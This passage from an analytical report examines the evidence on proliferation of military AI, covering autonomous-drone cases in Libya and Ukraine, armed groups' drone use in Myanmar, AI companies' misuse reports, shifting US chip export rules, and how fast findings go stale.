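Download counts and test scores show what armies and armed groups could do with AI. To learn what they have done with it, researchers rely on individual cases from UN expert panels, wreckage, journalists, and AI companies' threat reports on misuse of their models. As with other records of proliferation, a long list of cases from one war may partly reflect how many investigators work there.

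| Evidence | Who gathers it | How others can check it | What it often misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN expert panel | Independent experts who monitor sanctions | A sanctions committee reviews the report and governments can reply, but some witnesses stay anonymous | How a weapon's software was set |
| Wreckage | Military engineers and intelligence services | Other people can photograph the parts, and manufacturers can identify them | Weapons that explode completely or come down behind enemy lines |
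| Journalism | Reporters, often with help from one side | Readers can look at named sources and photographs, and rival reporters can go back to the scene | Wars that reporters can't reach |
| Company threat report | The company's own staff | Hardly anyone can, because the company holds the records | People who use another company's model or a downloaded one |

### Inventories of autonomous weapons

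The most careful public inventory, *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is nearly nine years old. In this SIPRI study, Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) listed 381 military systems, each with an autonomous function in at least one of five areas: mobility, targeting, intelligence, working with other systems, or monitoring its own condition. They concentrated on systems that 12 large arms-producing countries had deployed or were developing. They looked for three independent sources for each system, including interviews, company websites and YouTube videos. They often could not find three, so they colour-coded each entry by how reliable its information was.

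Many of the 381 systems were not autonomous weapons. Only 175 were armed, 195 were unarmed, and the status of the other 11 was unclear. Autonomy helped with some part of targeting in 154 systems, but in 50 of these it only advised an operator, who decided whether to fire. The weapons that could find and attack targets by themselves were mostly defensive, such as guns that shoot down incoming missiles. Loitering munitions were the only offensive type known to have this ability.

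Few of these systems used AI as most people now understand it. Target-recognition software dates from the 1970s, and in 2017 it still compared sensor readings with stored descriptions, such as the shape and height of a tank or the sound of a submarine. Machine learning in weapons was still experimental.

The inventory is also more useful for studying innovation than proliferation, because it started with the countries that make the most weapons. It lists the users of each system, but nobody looked systematically at what smaller armies had bought. It also omits guided missiles and torpedoes, because listing them would have required a separate study.

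Campaign groups have made their own lists. PAX's *Where to draw the line* (2017) identified systems that can select and attack targets with automated functions. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022) reported that the United States, Western Europe, South Korea and Israel used to lead the field, but more producers had since appeared in China, Russia, Turkey and Eastern Europe. Both groups want limits on such weapons, which gives them a reason to include borderline cases. The lists also use different criteria, so a longer list in a later year wouldn't show that autonomous weapons had spread. Repeating SIPRI's exercise would have been most useful after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but nobody seems to have done so.

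### The label "AI-enabled"

*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) notes that there is no universally accepted definition of, or test for, a fully autonomous weapon. The most widely cited definition, from a US military directive, covers weapons that can choose and attack targets by themselves after someone has switched them on, with no more input from a human operator. Drones that people call "AI-enabled" work in very different ways.

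With last-mile guidance, a pilot finds and marks a target, and software steers the drone for the final seconds, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Both Russia and Ukraine use this routinely, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) describes other systems that become autonomous only as a fail-safe, when they lose contact with their operators. A fully autonomous drone flies to an area and selects its own target. All of these drones can have the same airframe, camera and computer, so investigators can't tell from a photograph which kind a drone is and need its software.

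Makers and governments often have reasons to exaggerate. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian firm, says its guidance modules raise hit rates two to five times. China's state broadcaster showed one soldier controlling a swarm of more than 200 drones, but nobody has independently verified this. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year. Without a starting number, readers can't tell whether that means a rise from 100 strikes to 1,000 or from 1,000 to 10,000.

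Victims of an attack may also overstate the attacker's technology. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet, reported that an upgraded Russian Shahed drone contained an Nvidia Jetson computer. Ukrainian experts believed the computer could support target recognition, but this purpose was an inference. Tom's Hardware relayed stronger claims about another Shahed version, the MS001, from a LinkedIn post by a Ukrainian major general. He also complained in the post about slow procurement in Ukraine, and claims about an advanced enemy strengthen the case for faster spending.

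Armies accused of unlawful attacks have an incentive to understate their use of AI. The Israeli military told the *Guardian* that it had no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives and that Lavender, which journalists had described as an AI targeting system, was a database for cross-referencing intelligence. Even when a military does use AI, the AI may not be the cause of an error. War on the Rocks (2026) recounts an allegation that an algorithm relying on outdated data picked out a school in Iran, which American forces then struck. The same data could have misled a human analyst.

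The label "AI-enabled drone" does not show whether software or a soldier chooses the target, but some surveys repeat it. For example, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) applies it to the Russian KUB-BLA and Lancet-3 and the American-made Switchblade and Phoenix Ghost.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim that an autonomous weapon attacked people concerns the Kargu-2, a small quadcopter made by the Turkish state-owned company STM that dives onto its target and explodes. In March 2020 Libya's UN-recognised government, with Turkish support, launched an offensive against the forces of the commander Khalifa Haftar. A UN panel of experts described the fighting in a report a year later.

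Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints the relevant paragraphs of the panel's report for a casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross. The panel wrote that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", along with other loitering munitions, had hunted down Haftar's retreating troops. It said the autonomous systems had been programmed to attack without a data link to the operator, which it called a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

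The press noticed the passage about two months after publication. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) qualified its headline by saying it was unclear whether any soldiers had died. The Observer, a Ugandan newspaper, wrote that Kargu-2s had carried out swarm attacks and called this the first success for AI-equipped drones. The panel's account of the battle doesn't mention a swarm or describe the attacks as the first of their kind.

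The story makes several separate claims, and the evidence gets weaker from one to the next:

- **The weapon was in Libya.** This is fairly secure. The Observer reports that people later recovered the remains of a Kargu-2, and the panel called Turkey's introduction of advanced military technology a decisive element in Haftar's defeat.
- **It took part in the pursuit.** The panel implies this, but its "or" leaves open which weapon hit which convoy. The government's side also had howitzers and rocket launchers.
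- **Someone had set it to attack without a link.** The panel states this as fact. According to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, the allegations came from people whose names were confidential.
- **It attacked in that mode.** The panel never quite says so. A weapon can have a setting that nobody uses.
- **It killed someone.** Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out that the panel does not say this for certain.

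One piece of apparent evidence for deaths seems to be a misreading. An article in The Verge, which Rešlová also reprints, says the panel reported that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties". In the panel's text, that phrase comes directly after a mention of Haftar's Pantsir anti-aircraft systems and is followed by their operating mode. The panel was probably describing the loss of missile launchers, although people may well have died in them.

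Turkish officials and the manufacturer, STM, denied the story. The EurAsian Times quotes STM's chief executive as saying that an operator has to press a button and can cancel the attack. But according to The Independent, STM had promoted the Kargu as using machine learning to select and engage targets, and had said that 20 of them could work together. Both statements can be true if the drone can attack by itself but Turkish forces don't let it. The case still shows why a maker's word is poor evidence either way, because STM gained from advertising autonomy to buyers and from denying it after a UN report.

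Experts who read the same paragraphs disagreed. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies unconventional weapons, thought the panel "heavily implies" that machine learning chose the targets. Jack McDonald of King's College London accepted that the drone could choose targets that way but said we don't necessarily know that it did. Kallenborn added that a Kargu-2 looks the same whether it flies autonomously or under manual control. Flight logs or software from a recovered drone might have settled the question, but nobody seems to have published any.

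According to press coverage in the AI Incident Database, the UN declined to comment and said the report had gone to a sanctions committee for review.

The dispute drew attention away from the better evidence of proliferation. Whether or not the drone chose its own targets, Turkey supplied one side of a civil war with a weapon that its maker advertised as autonomous. The side that used it was the recognised government, so this was not a case of an armed group obtaining AI.

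### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026 about six small Russian drones flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, 14 km from the front. One missed, hit an apartment building and killed three civilians. *The New York Times* reported in August that software had chosen the target. According to Meduza's summary of the investigation, *NYT* (2026), the drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with a pilot, and none was transmitting. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin computers inside other drones of the same type that had failed to explode. The computers were not encrypted, so Ukrainian specialists could read the terrain images stored for navigation and the code listing the kinds of object the drone should attack. They concluded that an operator had sent the drone to the petrol station and that it would then have looked for something it recognised there,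 probably propane tanks.

This evidence is much better than that from the Libyan case. Reporters photographed the computers, and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* says that Nvidia identified them from the pictures, although the company had nothing to gain by doing so. The code is the most important evidence, because a missing antenna would also fit a drone that follows stored images to fixed coordinates, as older missiles do.

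The evidence still has gaps. Meduza notes that the article doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, so the account of its behaviour is partly inferred from similar drones. The specialists who examined the code were working with one side in the war. The drone also missed, so nobody saw it hit an object it had picked out.

The story also shows how one piece of evidence can look like many. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026), published by the news site Semafor, relied on the *Times* investigation, as did reports in Meduza, The Insider and the Hindustan Times. A researcher who counted articles would find at least five reports of the strike, all based on the same examination of the wreckage.

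Ukraine had reached similar conclusions about the V2U, another Russian drone. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, Ukrainian analysts found that it had no parts for communicating with an operator but had enough computing power to recognise targets. They also reported seeing these drones choose targets and fly in coordinated groups.

The evidence against Ukraine is weaker. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) discusses a claim that ten Ukrainian drones in "Terminator mode" cut their communication links and killed Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, and the government has not confirmed it. Doing so would be awkward for Kyiv, which officially doesn't field weapons that attack without human involvement,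 but a developer might also want credit for the first such attack.

The table sorts these cases by strength of evidence. "Confirmed" means the claim doesn't depend on the word of one interested party.

| Case | Confirmed | Alleged | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kargu-2, Libya, 2020 | Turkish military technology reached the government's side | Someone had programmed the drone to attack without a link | It attacked people without human control |
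| "Terminator mode", about 2024 | Nothing | Ten drones killed soldiers without human control | Ukraine could field such drones more widely |
| V2U | Nothing beyond Ukrainian findings | The drones lack operator links and choose targets | Russia has moved to full autonomy with this model |
| Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | Three people died, and similar drones carried Nvidia computers | The code told the drone which objects to attack | The drone that killed them was choosing its own target |

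There have probably been more autonomous attacks than have been confirmed. Small Wars Journal points out that a drone without a data link may leave no operator's log or video. The Zaporizhzhia investigators were also lucky that the computers were unencrypted. If Russia encrypts the next version, investigators may find less evidence even as Russia uses more of these drones.

### What other countries get from Ukraine

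Battlefield data, as well as weapons, can spread from a war. On 24 August 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, signed an agreement that made Britain the first foreign partner with access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs. According to War on the Rocks, Britain will be able to train its military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data, and in return Ukraine will get support from British research and development.

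SIPRI's arms-transfers database would not record this agreement, because no weapons are transferred. But the data could be more valuable than a shipment of drones. Boulanin and Verbruggen found in 2017 that a lack of training data was holding back target recognition, partly because armies classify their data. Steckler found the same shortage in the American military in 2026. Ukraine has an unusually large supply of recent examples, such as vehicles under camouflage or seen through smoke.

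It is too early to say how much Britain will gain. A model trained to find Russian vehicles in Ukrainian fields may do worse in a desert or at sea, and the British forces would still have to fit it into their own systems. Britain already had capable armed forces and AI researchers, so the agreement is closer to strengthening an existing holder of the technology than to creating a new one. But the method could also work for a country with much less, since an army that couldn't collect such data in peacetime could get it from an ally in a few months. The two governments chose to publicise this agreement, but Russia could give its own partners similar data without telling anyone.

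Experience also spreads, and it is even harder to record. CSIS describes how Russian drone projects often begin outside the official arms industry. Civilian engineers experiment quickly, and the state expands production once a design has worked in battle. One example is the Molniya, the type of drone that struck Zaporizhzhia. Engineers who learn this way could take their knowledge abroad without any equipment. LSE IDEAS's *How Myanmar's War Became the World's Second Biggest Drone Fight* (2026) describes China and Russia as playing a critical role in Myanmar's drone war, where both sides have learned largely by doing.

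Wreckage from Ukraine also provides evidence about transfers into Russia. Nvidia says that it doesn't sell Jetson modules there but that resellers do, and that it can't track each device. The Insider reports that Ukrainian intelligence found one in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M. The module's markings showed that it was made in March 2025, so Russia must have obtained it after Western governments imposed sweeping export restrictions. Few other sources can date a transfer so firmly. Ukrainian authorities say that about 60 percent of the foreign components in Russian weapons arrive through China, but they haven't shown that this applies to Jetson modules.

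Better-enforced export controls would probably not have stopped this trade. According to the Hindustan Times, students and start-ups can buy the Jetson Orin for as little as $249, and neither the Wassenaar Arrangement nor the 35-government Missile Technology Control Regime covers the autonomy software for small drones or the chips that run it.

### Armed groups

Armed groups have used many drones, but there is very little evidence that they have used AI to guide the aircraft. The best records come from Myanmar, where the army seized power in 2021. ACLED, which collects reports of political violence, dates the first drone attack by resistance groups to December 2021 and has since counted more than 2,100 of their drone strikes in over 600 places. A January 2026 study for UNIDIR by Bata and Figueiredo finds that Myanmar has one of the world's highest rates of drone use by armed groups. The study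 examines which groups fly drones, where they fly them, what they target, and how they build and modify them.

Some of the groups have specialised. ACLED names two drone units linked to the Karen National Union, an ethnic armed organisation, and another group, Shar Htoo Waw, that trains other fighters and supplies them with materials. A list of arms deals between states would not include such transfers of skill between armed groups.

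The resistance did not keep its advantage. DW's *Myanmar's armed rebel groups lose edge in drone warfare* (2025) reported that by July 2025 the army was rapidly catching up and might have been ahead. Myanmar Peace Monitor's *Junta Drone Strikes Continue to Rise Across Myanmar* (2026) had recorded 55 drone strikes by 25 February 2026, of which the army carried out 40 and the resistance's People's Defence Forces 12. These counts depend on who reports the strikes, and people in resistance areas may report the army's attacks more readily than their own side's. Still, the reversal fits Horowitz's argument about adoption capacity better than the view that cheap technology favours the weak. Weak groups adopted cheap drones first, but the army had more money to buy them in bulk.

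Estimates of the global pattern are less consistent. According to the introduction to an expert panel in War on the Rocks, the Middle East and North Africa account for more than 90 percent of drone attacks by non-state groups. For Myanmar's 2,100 strikes to fit within the remaining 10 percent, there would have to be more than 21,000 such attacks worldwide. That is possible, but the two figures more likely cover different years or use different definitions of an attack.

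None of these figures measures the spread of AI, because a strike by a human pilot counts the same as one by a drone that found its own target. Most of the weapons that experts describe in Myanmar are adapted commercial drones and home-made aircraft, which don't need AI. To measure the use of AI guidance, investigators would have to recover computers from armed groups' drones and examine the software, as Ukrainian specialists did with Russian drones. Many groups could easily afford a $249 computer, so the lack of evidence may not last. Training software to recognise targets reliably would be harder, unless a group could get trained software from someone else.

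Armed groups may already use AI in less visible ways. UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, says they use it to plan, carry out and supply operations, and the institute's October 2026 initiative on misuse will focus on them. The account in Boston 25 News includes no examples, so his statement is only expert testimony. The initiative could help by publishing specific cases, with the evidence for each. Geiss said UNIDIR's new centre on AI had received money from all five major nuclear powers, which is more backing than most researchers have. But UNIDIR may find it difficult to publish evidence against groups that one of those governments supports.

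### What AI companies can see

AI companies have evidence that nobody else has, because users of their online models leave a record of what they asked and what the model answered. According to War on the Rocks, a threat report that Anthropic published in 2026 describes a range of actors using AI for cyber attacks, weapon development and influence operations that stay below the level of open war. The report also found that these actors were improving and gaining new abilities with widely available models. The ransomware operations that relied on Claude are an example of misuse that a company can detect.

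These records are good evidence that someone asked for help. As in the disputes over distillation, they are weaker evidence of who asked, and outsiders can't check the company's judgement about that. The records also seldom include what happened next. A user who asked about a weapon may never have built it, and a company usually learns that a cyber attack succeeded only if a victim reports it or the attacker returns to the model with the results.

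The company also chooses which cases to describe. A report can show that the company's safety team is alert and support its argument for regulation, but the company might be less willing to report misuse that it failed to notice for months.

A larger problem is that each company sees only its own users. Suppose 100 hostile groups use AI, 40 through one company's service and 60 with models they have downloaded. The company detects 30 of its 40 and closes their accounts, and all 30 switch to downloaded models. Its next report could describe at most ten groups, yet all 100 would still be using AI. The best open-weight models are only months behind the closed ones, so many of these groups would lose little by switching.

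Researchers could estimate what newspapers and customs records had both missed by comparing them, but it would be difficult to do the same with two companies' lists of groups. A group banned by one company may move to the other, and a group happy with one service may never try the other. These behaviors would bias the estimate in opposite directions. The companies would also have to share information about users and agree on which accounts belonged to the same group.

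The most important military cases may never appear in any threat report. The target-recognition software in the Zaporizhzhia drone ran on the drone itself, so no AI company received a request from it. When PLA Unit 96941 trained its own model on summaries from GPT-3.5, OpenAI could at most have seen the requests for summaries. Threat reports cover use that breaks a company's rules, so armies that follow those rules can adopt its models without appearing in them. War on the Rocks mentions reports that the American military used Claude in its operation in Venezuela, and a company has no reason to list a paying customer as a threat. Anthropic did refuse to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, according to the Hindustan Times.

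## How quickly the findings go out of date

Researchers often publish evidence on dual-use AI years after collecting it. The surveillance trade records, for example, end in 2021, and the current version of the study that uses them dates from 2025. In the meantime the technology may improve, making old measurements of its capability too low. Governments may rewrite their export rules, altering the conditions a study measured. Buyers may also move to other suppliers, and a new supplier can change which countries receive the technology.

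### When the technology changes

Suppose a team measures the longest task that AI agents can complete and publishes its results t months after its data end. If that length doubles every d months, it has meanwhile grown by a factor of

growth = 2^(t/d)

In 2026, both AISI and Anthropic estimated that the length of tasks AI agents can handle was doubling about every four months. If a study is published 24 months after its data ends, that length would have doubled six times, a 64-fold increase. Agents that could handle one-hour tasks when the data ended would be handling 64-hour tasks, more than a week and a half of full-time work, when the study was published.

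The size of the error depends heavily on the doubling time. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) puts it at four to seven months for certain software tasks. At seven months, the same delay produces about 11-fold growth. These figures come from agents working on software, so they are a poor guide to other dual-use AI, such as programs that recognise vehicles from a drone.

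Tests also go out of date. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions meant to be hard for AI, rose from 8 to 45 percent in 16 months, according to the United Nations panel. On GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, the best models' scores rose from 36 percent in 2023 to around 95 percent. Once all the leading models score near the top, a test can't show which is stronger, so a team can't update an old study by rerunning the same test.

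But the 64-fold figure describes what the best models can do, not what people do with them. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), the share of American firms using AI rose from about 18 to 22 percent between November 2025 and July 2026. That is growth of about a fifth in eight months, during which the length of task would have quadrupled if it doubled every four months. At half a percentage point a month, the share of firms would take three years to double from 18 percent.

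The comparison is imperfect, because the share of firms using AI can't exceed 100 percent and counts a firm that uses it once a week the same as one that uses it all day. Firms also differ from armies, and some organisations move faster because they already have a way to deliver software to their staff, as the Pentagon did with GenAI.mil. Still, a study of what models can do may be badly out of date after two years, while a study of how a military trains its staff to use them may need only small corrections.

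### When the rules change

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes export rules, has revised its limits on AI chips repeatedly since 2022. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) covers the changes up to September 2025, and *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), by the law firm Miller & Chevalier, continues to July 2026. The most detailed accounts of the November 2026 rule are *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) by Morrison Foerster and *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) by Holland & Knight, both also law firms.

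| Date | What Washington did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted sales to China of advanced chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and of equipment for making such chips | Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 to fall just under the limits |
| October 2023 | Tightened the limits to catch the A800 and H800 | Nvidia designed the H20 |
| December 2024 | Restricted high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment | Beijing reportedly pressed Washington to relax the memory limits |
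| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted all countries into three tiers for chip licences and controlled the weights of the strongest closed models | BIS announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, and formally removed most of it in November 2026 |
| April 2025 | Required a licence for the H20 | BIS approved sales in August 2025, and the government was to receive 15 percent of the proceeds |
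| May 2025 | Required licences for chip-design software sold to China | BIS dropped the requirement in July 2025, after China agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets |
| September 2025 | Issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones | BIS suspended it in November 2025 |
| January 2026 | Began to review applications to sell the H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming refusal | Beijing restricted imports of the chip |
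| July 2026 | Eased controls for the United Arab Emirates | BIS added a new licence requirement for the country in November 2026 |
| November 2026 | Required licences for chips in data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | BIS is taking public comments until January 2027 |

The suspension of the Affiliates Rule was due to end in November 2026, but BIS extended it to 10 January 2027 (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026).

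Even the start and end dates of a rule can be unclear. The AI Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies generally didn't have to comply until 15 May, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). BIS announced the rule's withdrawal two days before that deadline, but the text stayed in the federal regulations until 19 November 2026, when BIS made the withdrawal formal. A researcher who marked the rule as "in force" for all 22 months would attribute that period's trade to a policy that most companies never had to follow.

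Exporters were uncertain too. Morrison Foerster describes a lack of clarity after May 2025 about parts of the Diffusion Rule that repeated older guidance. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* reports that in May 2026 BIS had to remind exporters that they still needed a licence to send advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies abroad, a requirement from 2023 that the withdrawal had not affected. Some companies may have mistakenly ignored this requirement, so the rule's practical effect could differ from its legal effect.

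A fixed limit can also become stricter even if its wording stays the same. As chipmakers improve their products, more of the chips that other countries use exceed the limit, and the chips China may buy fall further behind. These improvements can also make loosening a rule matter less. By the time Nvidia could ship the H200 to China, its best chips were two generations ahead of the H200, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

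### Why the effect of a changing rule is hard to estimate

The simplest way to estimate the effect of a rule is to compare trade before and after it. Suppose buyers in one country import 100 chips a month, and a new rule cuts this by 40 percent, to 60, while officials enforce it. Buyers hear about the rule early and import 150 a month for the three months before it starts. Officials stop enforcing it after four months, and imports return to 100 a month.

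A researcher who compares the twelve months before the rule with the twelve months after it would count 1,350 chips before (9 × 100 + 3 × 150) and 1,040 after (4 × 60 + 8 × 100). That is a fall of 23 percent, little more than half the true effect. The researcher could instead look only at the four months of enforcement, but four observations are very few, and buyers with chips in storage would have bought less in those months anyway.

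Stockpiling of this kind is a problem because BIS takes so long to develop its controls that companies may see them coming, as the Congressional Research Service notes. Terms that Chinese antitrust officials set in 2020 also require Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its processors. The H800, one of the redesigned chips, was on sale in China for about seven months, and DeepSeek used it for its language model. Studies of whether the 2022 rule slowed Chinese AI therefore examine a rule that left a fairly close substitute on the market.

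Washington also used some of the rules as leverage in negotiations. The licence requirement for chip-design software lasted about five weeks and ended as part of a deal over magnets. Washington often changes tariffs or negotiates with Beijing at the same time as it changes an export rule, so a researcher would find it hard to separate the effects.

Nvidia's H200 chip was subject to both American and Chinese trade rules in 2026. In January, BIS began to review applications to export it to China case by case if sellers met security requirements (*Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). In July, Li reported that more Chinese buyers had American licences but that deliveries were still negligible (*US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, 2026). In August, James described the first deliveries to ByteDance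 and Tencent under Chinese import licences (*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Each company's American licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

Sales then rose, with Nvidia selling $2.4 billion of licensed chips and related products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. In November, Nvidia said it was no longer shipping any. About 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

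A researcher whose data ended in July would have concluded that the January decision did almost nothing, while one whose data ended in October would have found billions of dollars of trade. Neither would have measured the effect of the American decision alone, because Beijing decided how many chips could enter. Nvidia announced the halt on 17 November, a day after Washington moved to tighten its rules on foreign data centres. The company gave no reason, and Beijing's restrictions explain the halt at least as well as Washington's move does.

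Changes in enforcement also affect the records that researchers use to study smuggling. BIS received $44 million more for enforcement in its 2026 budget and has asked for another $215 million for 2027, which Miller & Chevalier says would more than double the size of its enforcement team. The number of cases could therefore rise even if smuggling fell. Cases also take years to finish, so counting them by the year of the plea can put the trade in the wrong period. The design-software company Cadence, for example, pleaded guilty in 2025 to illegal exports to a Chinese military university for sales made between 2015 and 2021.

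### When the supplier changes

CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* concludes that American chip controls have made limited progress towards their aims but have clearly accelerated Beijing's long-standing drive for self-reliance in chips. James reported that by August 2026 Chinese-made chips had taken over much of the market that Nvidia wanted to return to.

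Counts of Nvidia chips cover a shrinking share of China's computing power. If next year's estimate of smuggled chips is lower than the last one, the cause could be better enforcement or better chips from Huawei. Researchers would need figures for Chinese production to tell the two apart.

Customers can change along with suppliers, as they did when China began to export armed drones. If Chinese companies begin to export AI chips in large numbers, governments that can't get American licences may become the main buyers, and findings about who receives Nvidia's chips would not apply to them. Some of these buyers may also keep their chips secret, because BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate American controls.

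### When laboratories choose their users

Until recently, researchers could usually assume that paying customers in permitted countries had access to the best closed models. That assumption became less safe in 2026. The United Nations panel reported in July that leading developers had begun to restrict access to models that exceed certain risk thresholds. The developers set these thresholds themselves, and nobody outside the companies verifies them in a standard way.

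In September, OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber ability in its safety framework. Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber features. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI says it plans to widen access, so any list of who has these features will go out of date.

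This makes the gap between open and closed models harder to define, at least for cyber ability. An open model might come close to the version of Astra available to ordinary customers and still be far behind the one available to selected testers. Researchers who estimate a lag will have to specify which version they used, and they may not be able to test the restricted one.

Restricted access could also produce better records than open sale. A company that admits selected users must know who they are, so it could publish how many are companies, universities or government agencies, and in which countries. Outsiders have rarely had such complete data on a dual-use technology. The figures would cover only that company's users, and they would become much less informative once an open model reached similar ability. If AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag in cyber ability held for Astra,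 an open model would match it between January and April 2027. The lag could easily be longer, since closed models made unusually large jumps in cyber ability in 2026.

### Which findings last

Findings about organisations and motives tend to stay accurate longer than findings about products. The judgements in the table are rough because nobody seems to have measured how long results in this field remain valid.

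| Finding | How long it will probably hold | What could end it sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Militaries struggle to fit AI into their existing systems and habits | Many years | New units that are built around AI from the start |
| Threats and a wish for status lead governments to seek new weapons | Many years | Prices so low that governments buy without a strong motive |
| Non-democracies are more likely to get armed drones | Until the main exporters change | A new exporter with different customers |
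| Open models trail closed ones by a few months | Months | One strong release, or tighter limits on closed models |
| An attempt at a simulated cyber attack costs about a dollar with an open model | Months | The next cheaper or better model |
| A list of the armies and groups that have a given ability | Years for large weapons, months for downloadable software | An open release that anyone can copy |

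The evidence for organisational barriers is strong, since studies of American weapons buying reached the same conclusions for roughly five decades while the weapons changed greatly. Findings about motives have a similar record. Researchers linked threats first to nuclear programmes and later to drones, though Bell's tests of the nuclear literature are a reason not to rely too heavily on any single cause.

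Some findings last longer partly because they are vague. The claim that large organisations change slowly is hard to refute, but it gives little help to a planner who needs to know whether a particular armed group can use a particular model next year. A more specific claim, such as "open models are four months behind", can be wrong within weeks.

Organisational barriers might also weaken faster than they have in the past. The United Nations panel points out that AI spreads partly through new firms built around it, as well as through old firms that adapt. An armed group or a newly formed drone unit has fewer old systems and habits to overcome, so findings from the Pentagon may not apply to it. AI can also do some of the integration work itself. The barriers most likely to remain depend on people's authority and incentives, such as the services' insistence on their own contracts during the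 Replicator Initiative.

### Remedies

The easiest remedy is to date every claim, so that readers can judge how much to discount an old figure. A study should name the month its data end, the versions of the models it tested and the export rules in force at the time. Even careful writers sometimes omit these details. The United Nations panel's July 2026 report states in its body that 75 percent of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers was in the United States in 2025, but its summary gives the figure in the present tense, as a recent estimate. Many readers will see only the summary and repeat the number as current.

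Keeping a dataset current is more useful than compiling it once, and much more expensive. SIPRI has maintained its arms-transfers database for decades, but academics who build a dataset for a single project have no comparable reason to update it after they publish. Funders could change that by paying for upkeep as well as new papers.

The United Nations panel also recommends monitoring AI systems after release through incident reports and anonymous summaries of use. This monitoring works least well for downloaded models, which proliferation researchers most need to track, because developers can't see how people use them. The European Union will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, but its AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes.

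Researchers can also commit to their indicators in advance so that they can't redefine success after seeing the results. For example, a team could decide now to count every army with documented, routine use of a language model, specify which documents it will accept, and repeat the count each January. It could then define "soon" as a set number of years and test the claim that cheap software spreads soon after release.

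Fixed indicators can be gamed. Nvidia knew the limits in the chip rules and designed chips to fall just below them, and a developer who knows which test will matter can train for it. Indicators can also stop working, as saturated benchmarks do. A team could reduce both problems by using several indicators and stating in advance when it will retire one, such as when the best models pass 90 percent. When it replaces a test, it should run the old and new ones side by side for a year, so that it doesn't mistake the effect of switching tests for a real change.

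Scored forecasts are the most demanding remedy. A forecaster gives a probability p, and once the outcome is known, o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is

score = (p − o)²

and lower is better. Suppose one analyst gives an 80 percent chance that the Affiliates Rule will take effect by the end of January 2027, and another gives 30 percent. If it does, they score 0.04 and 0.49. If it doesn't, they score 0.64 and 0.09. One question proves little, but over dozens of questions the scores show whose understanding of the subject is worth trusting.

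Most writing on export rules can't be scored this way. In mid-2026 Miller & Chevalier wrote that the Affiliates Rule would take effect in November without further action by BIS, unless trade negotiations or other factors led to a delay. BIS did delay it. The statement was reasonable advice for clients, but it could hardly have been wrong because it allowed for a delay.

Forecasts about proliferation are also hard to score, because someone has to establish what happened. If an army secretly adopts a Chinese model, the judges will record that it didn't, and the forecaster who expected it will get a bad score despite being right. Rare events are another problem, as they are in predicting nuclear proliferation, because a forecaster who always answers "no" looks accurate. Forecasting is therefore best suited to events that leave a public record, such as new rules, model releases and the findings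 of UN panels. Organisers should compare each forecaster's score with the score from always predicting the historical rate.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

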